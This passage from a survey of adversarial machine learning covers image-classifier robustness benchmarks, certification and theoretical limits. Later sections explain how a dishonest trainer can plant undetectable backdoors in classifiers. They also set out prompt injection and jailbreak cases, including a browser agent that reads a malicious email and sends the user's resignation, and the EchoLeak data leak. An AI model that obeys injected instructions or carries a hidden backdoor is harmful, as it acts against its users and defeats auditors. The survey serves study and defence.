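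| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network in the last row still ranks first. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and by less than 8 in the next four, even though the later networks trained on far more images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.76% in 2025, but this result is not in the ranking. They used a transformer, a different type of network from those in the table, and trained it for much longer than usual.

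### The price in ordinary accuracy

The table understates how much clean accuracy is now lost to robustness. It shows a loss of only about one point, but the ordinary network in the first row is an old one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models in the ranking with the best ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, and the 98 robust models trail it by 12 points on average. The ten most robust trail it by about 6.

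Some of this gap comes from the better designs of the best ordinary classifiers, not from adversarial training. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design, and the average gap on CIFAR-10 fell to 7.6 points. The gap is larger on harder tasks, reaching 17.5 points in the same comparison on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

Theoretical proofs about whether every robust classifier must lose accuracy in this way began to appear in 2018. For a company choosing a classifier, the average matters less than its own odds of being attacked. Losing six points of accuracy means six more mistakes in every hundred ordinary images, in exchange for protection the company may never need.

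### What more computing power would buy

The record in 2024 came from a study of whether sheer scale could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For synthetic images of perfect quality, it is

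L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become. Translated into accuracy, E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%.

Reaching that ceiling, even for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The record network had used a little over 10²¹. The estimate extends a curve by a factor of nearly a billion and could easily be wrong, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the job would take three years on the same processors.

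The formula describes one method and one family of networks, and better methods could change it. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves found that earlier researchers had used too large a network and too few training images. With the same amount of computation as the previous record, they trained a network that was less than a third as large and about one point more robust. This gain in efficiency is useful but tiny compared with a factor of a billion.

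Another possibility is to spend the computing power when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, tested this on models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, a picture of baseball players had an insult written on it. The researchers told the model to ignore any writing, while the attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat the insult.

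The instruction did nothing for a model without adversarial training, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. It helped a model with heavy adversarial training a lot, raising the attacker's loss, which is higher the further the attack is from success, from 12.4 to 21.1. Letting a model consider its instructions for longer showed the same pattern. Extra thinking may therefore make adversarial training more valuable but does not seem to replace it, perhaps because a model cannot follow instructions about an image it has already misread.

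### Pictures that fool people too

The ceiling of 90% was puzzling, because people were expected to find the altered images easy to classify. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each one. The three people then classified the unaltered versions, and were about 25 percentage points more accurate on those.

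If the people had correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. The network and most of the people chose the same wrong label for 39% of these. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

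This happens because a robust network ignores most of the faint patterns that mean nothing to a person but change an ordinary network's answer. The attacker therefore has to use the budget to draw something that looks like another object. McDonald and colleagues saw the same thing with a picture of a football. The attack had to give the ball corners to make a robust model call it a cube.

So a score of 100% on this benchmark is neither possible nor desirable. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and human accuracy would be 96.46%, a gap of 17 points. The human figure is rough, since it comes from three people familiar with the project. It may also overstate human robustness, because the attack targeted the network's weaknesses rather than theirs.

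### Proof by majority vote

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might lower it. A certificate gives a lower limit that no attack can change. The best-known way to obtain one for a large network is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

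The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes wins. Let pA be the share of votes for the winner and pB the share for the runner-up. The result is then certain to stay the same for every change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

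Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that 90% of the copies vote "dog" and 10% vote "cat". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The radius is a straight-line (L2) distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

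The proof rests on the fact that an attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "dog" and "cat" at right angles to the move. After a move of distance d, the share of votes for "dog" is then

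Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With d = 0.3 the share falls from 90% to 75%, and at 0.64 it reaches 50%, where "cat" draws level. Any other boundary is kinder to the defender.

None of this depends on how the network works or how the attacker searches. The randomised defences that failed did so because attackers could average over the randomness. Averaging does not defeat randomised smoothing, and Croce and colleagues, who generally distrust random defences, make an exception for it.

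Nobody knows pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a cautious lower bound, which gave each certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sampling makes certification slow and limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only about 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

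### What a certificate leaves out

The certified radius of 0.64 is too small to cover the usual budget of 8/255 per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.74. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a radius of 0.64 allows slightly less than 3/255 per value, and on larger photographs it allows even less.

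A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A network that labels every picture a cat would get the largest possible radius every time. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The proof doesn't cover poisoned training data, an attacker who submits a completely different picture, or changes that are large in this distance but mean little to a person, such as turning the picture slightly.

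On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before the classifier voted. These figures are high for a proof, but the radius is small. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in such a photograph, it allows a change of about a third of one brightness step per value.

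Proofs for the budget of 8/255 usually use a different method, which calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network could take if the pixels varied within the budget. The network that RobustBench lists with such a proof, from 2020, has a certified accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under the ranking's attacks is almost the same, at 32.64%. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and few people would accept a classifier that is wrong about more than half of ordinary photographs, even with such a proof.

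### Whether small changes matter to security

All of these results assume that the attacker can change an image only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues had already criticised this assumption in 2018. They described attackers who can start from scratch, such as spammers, others who must preserve an input's content but can alter it visibly, and others who need only an input that doesn't look suspicious.

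In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues used evidence from industry to show that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tactics, which is why security staff had not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. For instance, the makers of fraudulent web pages blurred or cropped company logos to get past a detector that looked for them. This is good evidence of what attackers did at the time, but weaker evidence of what they would do if the simple tactics stopped working, especially now that AI agents can write the more complicated attacks for them.

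Adversarial training can even help an attacker who is free to choose the picture. By Goodfellow's formula, an attacker needs about 1/r tries to find an error, where r is the classifier's error rate. With randomly chosen images, that would take about 200 tries against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and about 16 against the record robust network. If the attacker may also alter each image within the perturbation budget, the robust network fails after about 4 tries, though the undefended one would probably fail on the first.

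A network that resists small changes to an image doesn't reliably resist other kinds of change. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network recognised 74.4% of photographs in thick artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks recognised between 22% and 39%. Fog was an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helped on average across the kinds of damage in that test set.

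Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers against visible changes of any size, including coloured patterns laid over the picture. Attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in model size, but only about 3 points less often for the same increase in training data. Networks trained on images with these patterns learned to handle patterns of other shapes, but not patterns in new colours. People classified more than 93% of the images correctly even with the strongest patterns.

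Defenders of the small problem reply that it is a necessary first step. Mądry and colleagues called resistance to well-defined attackers a stepping stone, and Carlini and colleagues similarly treat it as a minimum. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli make a broader version of this argument in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They call adversarial examples a warm-up for getting AI systems to behave as people intend, because both require a system to behave well across a vast range of inputs that nobody can check one by one.

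As evidence, they adjusted random noise until a network classified it as a cat with over 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of cats. Because the images the network classifies as cats vary in so many directions, every photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them.

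Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, but even the best were far from the figure for photographs. Photographs are a slightly unfair standard, because people would also recognise many strange cats that no collection of photographs contains. But people would not see a cat in random noise, and adversarial training has only partly stopped networks from doing so.

Serban and colleagues distinguish researchers who study adversarial examples because attackers might use them from those who study them because they reveal that a network has not learned what people assume it has. This distinction settles part of the dispute, because the second reason is sound even if no attacker ever uses such examples.

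The value of resisting small changes depends on the application. One of the security studies that Croce and colleagues cite is about copyright filters. A person who uploads a pirated song needs it to sound almost the same as the original, so a filter that resists small changes would rule out much of what that person can try. A spam filter would gain far less protection for the same loss of accuracy.

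## 2018 onward: proofs of limits for classifiers and the replies to them

The most robust network in the CIFAR-10 ranking still fails on about a quarter of attacked photographs. When the best network failed on more than half, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible explanations in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much training data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

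Theorists have proved that no robust classifier exists for some tasks, and that building one for others would take too much data or computation. But the proofs all start from assumptions, and most of the argument since 2018 has been about whether real images satisfy them.

### Short steps on a large sphere

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues looked for limits that apply to every classifier, after seeing one defence after another fail. They began with inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where each point is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. A classifier divides the surface into regions, one for each class.

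Take a class whose region covers no more than half of the surface, and pick a member of that class at random. The probability that the classifier gets this point wrong, or would get it wrong after an attacker moved it by at most ε along the surface, is at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V is the density of the class at its densest point, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere.

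Suppose there are 1,001 dimensions and ε is 0.1, which is about 3% of the way to the opposite side of the sphere. Then the exponential term is e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and √(π/8) is about 0.63, so the formula becomes 1 − 0.0042V. For a class spread evenly over the whole sphere, V is 1, and at least 99.6% of its points are either already misclassified or within the attacker's reach. Such a class overlaps with every other class, so no classifier could do well on it anyway. But if two classes each cover half of the sphere, V is 2, and at least 99.2% of a class's points are within the attacker's reach even if the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered points.

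If the class is 1,000 times denser at its densest point than an even spread would be (V = 1,000), the formula gives a lower bound of −3.2. Probabilities can't be negative, so the bound is useless once V passes about 237.

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the band within 0.1 of the equator covers about 10% of the surface, but in 1,001 dimensions it covers more than 99%. This is because the squares of a point's 1,001 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate, including height above the equator, is only about 0.03. Nearly every point in one half of the sphere is therefore close to the other half. A straight cut through the middle is the best the defender can do, because any other region covering half of the surface is close to even more points.

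The theorem can count a correct change of answer as an adversarial example. If two classes actually meet at the equator, a point that crosses it has changed class, and the classifier should change its answer. Bartoldson and colleagues ran into the same problem with the attacked image of a horse that no longer looked like a horse.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It is strongest for images that look like random static. In real pictures, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the images occupy a small part of the space, which makes V much larger and the result weaker. The result is also weak when the budget limits the change to each pixel value, as it does in most benchmarks.

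They also showed that having many dimensions does not by itself make a task hard. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels adds many dimensions, but the best possible classifier can still withstand the same change per pixel. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, yet the photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues think this is because photographs vary in more complicated ways. They end by calling the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured.

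Other researchers reached related results in the same year. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Justin Gilmer and a different group of colleagues studied the task of telling apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, and proved a limit on how far a typical point can be from a classifier's nearest error. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that measuring each point's distance from the centre is an easy, robust solution to this task. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi and colleagues assumed that images come from a program that smoothly turns random numbers into pictures, and proved that no classifier of such images is robust. Bubeck and colleagues doubted that this assumption fits photographs, given how well people recognise them.

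Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to any data with strong concentration of measure. They counted an altered input as an error only if the classifier's answer differed from that input's own correct label. Their theorem therefore does not apply to a perfect classifier, but one that gets even 1% of inputs wrong may have errors close to almost every input.

### Measuring the geometry of real images

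*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested how strongly the last of these theorems applies to photographs. If a classifier has to make some errors, they do the least harm when they lie far from most other images. The researchers therefore drew boxes around the dense clusters of CIFAR-10 photographs and imagined a classifier that is wrong only outside the boxes. They then expanded this error region by the usual budget of 8/255 and counted how many photographs it reached.

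An error region containing 14% of the photographs grew to 29%. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar error rate without an attack, about 13%, but failed on 53% under attack. Concentration of measure can therefore explain at most about 29 of those 53 percentage points, and perhaps fewer, because a better search might find a region that grows less. On handwritten digits, the region grew to 8% and the network failed on 11% under attack, so that network was already close to the limit.

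When the researchers allowed fewer ordinary errors, a region with 6% of the photographs grew to 18%. The record-holding network of 2024 has about the same ordinary error rate and fails on 26% under attack, so later training has closed much of the gap. Mahloujifar and colleagues had suggested that there might be room for such progress, but they had shown only where the errors could lie, not how to train a classifier that keeps them there.

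Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier withstands changes of size ε on all but a share δ of inputs. Then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its members in a region whose volume is at most

C · e^(−nε)

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, for inputs in a ball of radius 1, the members must fit into about 10⁻¹³³ of that volume. Data like this are called localized. (Pal and colleagues say "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure has nearly the opposite effect.)

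Localization alone isn't enough, since two classes might occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are both localized and far enough apart. One of their examples uses the same sphere as Shafahi and colleagues. One class occupies a small cap around a chosen point, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The density at the chosen point is infinite, so the earlier bound is useless. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 threatens only the outermost tenth of the small class and almost none of the large class, because very little of a high-dimensional sphere is near the cap.

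Both theorems are correct but apply to different data. To find out which kind photographs are, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured the smallest box, suitably rotated, that holds all the images of a class. They write its volume as e^(−λn). For pictures of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the classes were extremely localized and became more so as the pictures grew. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to flip, crop and compress the images to get the 30,000 or more per class that the calculation needs.

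With λ = 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' result for images gives no guarantee unless the attacker can change a typical pixel value by about half the brightness range. Real attacks typically need changes of 1% of the range or less, so the theorem does not explain why attacks on photographs succeed.

Surprisingly, larger pictures were still easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three sets of images at four sizes, with and without defences. They measured the mean squared change that an attacker needed to succeed on 90% of images. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food, and by more than 20 for AI-generated pictures that the network had to sort by the program that made them. The necessary change to a typical pixel fell by a factor of about 2.5 to 5.

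Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier would have lost nothing if the extra pixels had been mere copies. The cause must therefore be either the finer detail in larger pictures or the way networks use it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle which, or whether geometry plays some part that the existing theorems miss.

### One strong clue and ten thousand faint ones

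Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be less accurate than an ordinary one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which it must be. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d faint features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1.

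When d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single faint feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses the faint features is much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η. Shifting each faint feature toward the wrong class leaves their average with the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

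No classifier can get the best of both. In 100 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is misleading in about 5. To be 99% accurate, a classifier may get only one input wrong, so it has to side with the faint features in at least four of those five cases. The attack makes the other 95 inputs look exactly like these five, with the strong feature pointing one way and the faint ones the other. The classifier will therefore side with the faint features in at least four fifths of them too, and get at most 19 right. In general, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

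(p / (1 − p)) · δ

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p = 0.95, an ordinary accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of up to 76%. More training data does not help, since the conflict is in the task itself.

The example resembles what Ilyas and colleagues later found in photographs, where networks use faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. However, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues objected in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the proof needs the two classes to overlap, and that classes of real images do not. The classes overlap in the artificial task because normal distributions extend without limit, but the paper reports clear gaps between classes in all four standard image sets it examined.

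In CIFAR-10, any two training photographs from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some pixel value. In a set of 73,257 photographed house numbers, the smallest such difference was 24 steps, excluding three duplicate or very noisy images. In tests on both sets, attackers may usually change each pixel value by at most 8 steps.

Yang and colleagues then proved that gaps like these make a perfectly accurate and robust classifier possible. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker changes a photograph of a dog by 8 steps, the changed photograph is 8 steps from the original and at least 46 from the nearest photograph of anything else, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

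Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, which nobody does. A program with only the training photographs would have to match each new photograph of a dog to them pixel by pixel, and new photographs are rarely that similar to old ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the sets. An attacker needed at most 8 steps to spoil Bartoldson and colleagues' image of a horse, so the true classes probably come closer together than the photographs do.

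Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods, which produce networks that perform much better on their training images than on new ones. In their test on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 44% on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of a related method from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy.

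Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's most accurate models may depend on faint features, and would then lose accuracy when robust training removes those features. Their account seems to describe current networks better. But Yang and colleagues are right that the proof doesn't carry over to photographs, so the loss of accuracy has been observed with today's methods but not proved unavoidable, and better methods might eliminate it.

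### More examples, but not always more labels

Another possibility is that accurate, robust classifiers exist but take more data to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple task with two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. As Bubeck and colleagues summarise the result, a single example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, because the clouds are far apart. To learn one that withstands a fixed change to every coordinate, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to √d. For 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, although the proof does not specify the constant factor.

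One example shows the direction from one cloud to the other fairly well, but with a small error in every coordinate. An attacker can exploit all these errors at once, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small changes. No algorithm or model avoids the need for extra training examples to resist such attacks. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on popular image sets.

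Bubeck and colleagues put an upper limit on the number of training examples needed to learn a robust classifier. If a list of candidate classifiers includes at least one robust one, a program can test each candidate on attacked versions of the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the examples. They took this as evidence that a shortage of data is not the main obstacle.

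The extra examples also don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. The first is ordinary mistakes, which require correct labels to measure. The second is how often a small change alters the answer, which can be measured by attacking unlabelled photographs. They proved that in a task like Schmidt and colleagues', robust learning with enough unlabelled data can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. The 2019 jump in the CIFAR-10 ranking, which came from extra unlabelled photographs, supports this result.

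### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

Trying every candidate classifier takes few examples but may take an astronomical amount of time. The main theorem of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn describes a task in which no method of the usual kind is much faster. In this task, a program can quickly find a simple linear classifier that does well on ordinary inputs. A moderate number of examples also contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding one takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

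The task starts with a cloud of random points in many dimensions. Its designer secretly picks a few directions along which the two classes form well-separated groups, arranged so that their average, spread and many other statistics match those of the original cloud. Someone who knows these directions can tell the classes apart even after large changes to the points, but anyone else who calculates statistics from the data finds almost no trace of the directions.

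The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, known as statistical query algorithms. Most standard methods are of this kind, including gradient descent, which adjusts a network according to the average slope of the loss over many examples. The proof doesn't cover a classifier that looks up the most similar training example, though Bubeck and colleagues expect that to fail too.

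In a second paper that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced this restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudo-random generator turns a short secret key into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. They used such a generator to construct a task with a robust classifier that tolerates changes almost as large as the inputs. As *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) explains, no efficient algorithm can learn even a slightly useful robust classifier for this task.

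Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that the robust patterns in photographs are hidden in a similar way. The success of adversarial training suggests that at least some of those patterns can be learned in practice. People's ability to recognise altered photographs at a glance shows only that a robust classifier can work quickly once it exists. A learning algorithm might still need far too long to find one.

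### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the people who train a classifier are dishonest, whereas in the earlier work the owner was trying to make it robust. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to alter an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

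Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company hides a check in the classifier that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal answer, and otherwise the answer is unchanged.

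The bank can send the classifier as many test applications as it likes, but to find even one on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differ, it would have to forge a signature. Forgery is infeasible if one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Customers who have bought altered applications can't work out how to alter new ones either. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had hoped for a detector that an attacker could know completely without finding the inputs it would wrongly accept. This construction has that property, but it protects the dishonest company.

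An expert who reads the model's code might notice the signature check. The second construction survives even that. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. Each hidden unit calculates a cosine:

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. The classifier adds up these values with trained weights, and the sign of the total decides the class.

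The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only when it draws the random weights. It chooses these weights so that adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. This shift turns each cosine into roughly its negative, so the total changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Weights chosen in this way look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart is a problem known as Continuous Learning With Errors, which other researchers had shown to be at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can solve these lattice problems in the worst case. If so, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.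 Their similar construction for another simple network relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

This matters for audits because an auditor usually examines a finished model. High accuracy on test data doesn't rule out a backdoor, and neither does inspecting the weights of this kind of network. Even a mathematical proof that the company ran the right program on the right data isn't enough, because the company cheated in choosing the random numbers. The bank would have to supply these itself, or have several parties generate them together so that only one of them has to be honest.

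The result also limits how well anyone can certify that a classifier is robust. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer finds an undetectable backdoor for it. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example close to every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust one. An efficient test that reliably certified robust classifiers would therefore wrongly certify the backdoored one too.

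A bank can still protect itself without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomized smoothing, whose guarantee holds even for a model from an untrusted source. But this stops only backdoors that need changes to the input much smaller than the noise, and a company that knows how much noise the bank will add can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change.

Retraining is a less reliable defense against backdoors, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with little increase in size, so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They don't know whether the backdoor in the random weights can survive further training, which most modern networks would undergo. That backdoor is also easy to steal, since anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. For large networks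 trained in the normal way, this backdoor is a proof of concept.

The proof also doesn't cover attackers who only insert bad training examples, as in the poisoning experiments on spam filters and language models. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way would probably leave statistical traces.

### What each theorem assumes

| Theorem | Main assumption | Do real data meet it? | What follows |
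|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues: most points are close to an error | No part of a class is very dense | No, image classes occupy tiny volumes | No proof that attacks on photographs must succeed |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues: a few errors are close to most inputs | The classifier makes some errors, and the data have strong concentration of measure | Partly, according to the 2019 measurements | Some failures may be unavoidable, but fewer than the networks of 2017 had |
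| Tsipras and colleagues: high accuracy rules out robustness | The classes overlap, and only faint features give high accuracy | The image sets that Yang and colleagues measured have gaps between classes | The loss of accuracy is real in current methods but may not be permanent |
| Schmidt and colleagues: robustness takes more examples | Each class is a round cloud of points | Not exactly, but experiments on images show a similar gap | Developers need more data, much of which can be unlabelled |
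| Bubeck and colleagues: a robust classifier exists but takes too long to find | The robust pattern leaves almost no trace in statistics | Nobody has shown this for photographs | More computing power might not be enough for some tasks |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: no efficient test detects a backdoor | The trainer is dishonest, and one-way functions exist or certain lattice problems are hard | The proof does not depend on particular data | Auditors need to check how a model was trained, including its random numbers |

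## 2022 onward: the same question asked of language models

The classifiers in those theorems choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model writes text. Developers can also connect a language model to email, files or a web browser so that it carries out tasks, and they call such a system an agent. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model acts on them against its user's wishes.

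Both are evasion attacks, like padding an advertisement with "meeting" and "agenda", so most of the earlier lessons still apply, including the need to test a defence against attackers who know about it. But for language models, unlike for images, it is not clear what counts as a mistake or how much an attacker is allowed to change.

### Instructions and data in one text

Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep their own commands separate from the typed text, so that the database never runs the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) and argues that a language model cannot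 separate commands from text in this way.

The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to recommend an interview. Nothing in the model's design ensures that it treats the recruiter's request as an instruction and the applicant's text as data. Developers can mark the CV as outside material, or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction.

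An agent that reads an attacker's text can do more harm than a spam filter, which can at worst put a message in the wrong folder, because the agent can do whatever its tools allow. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, mentions EchoLeak, a vulnerability of this kind in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could use it to extract data without the user doing anything. It has a CVE number (CVE-2025-32711), like a bug in ordinary software.

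### Harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences, doubt that research on large language models (LLMs) is going any better. They wrote a position paper with Javier Rando and Jie Zhang in 2025, which the four retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for a conference in 2026. They argue that researchers have moved on from a small problem they never solved to large ones that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

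Jailbreaking is hard to define as a problem because the attacks have no natural limit. For images, a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker may change the input, makes sense because the right answer depends on the input. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has achieved nothing, since "dog" is then the correct label. A developer who wants a model never to explain how to build a bomb wants this whatever the user has written, so there is no original input that the attack must stay close to. Without a limit, adversarial training has no set of allowed changes to search, and a certificate has no radius within which to guarantee the model's behavior.

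"Harmful" has no formal definition either. Even people often can't tell whether a model's bomb-making instructions would work, unless they are experts. Some outputs look harmful but reveal no weakness, as when a model only repeats the user's own text.

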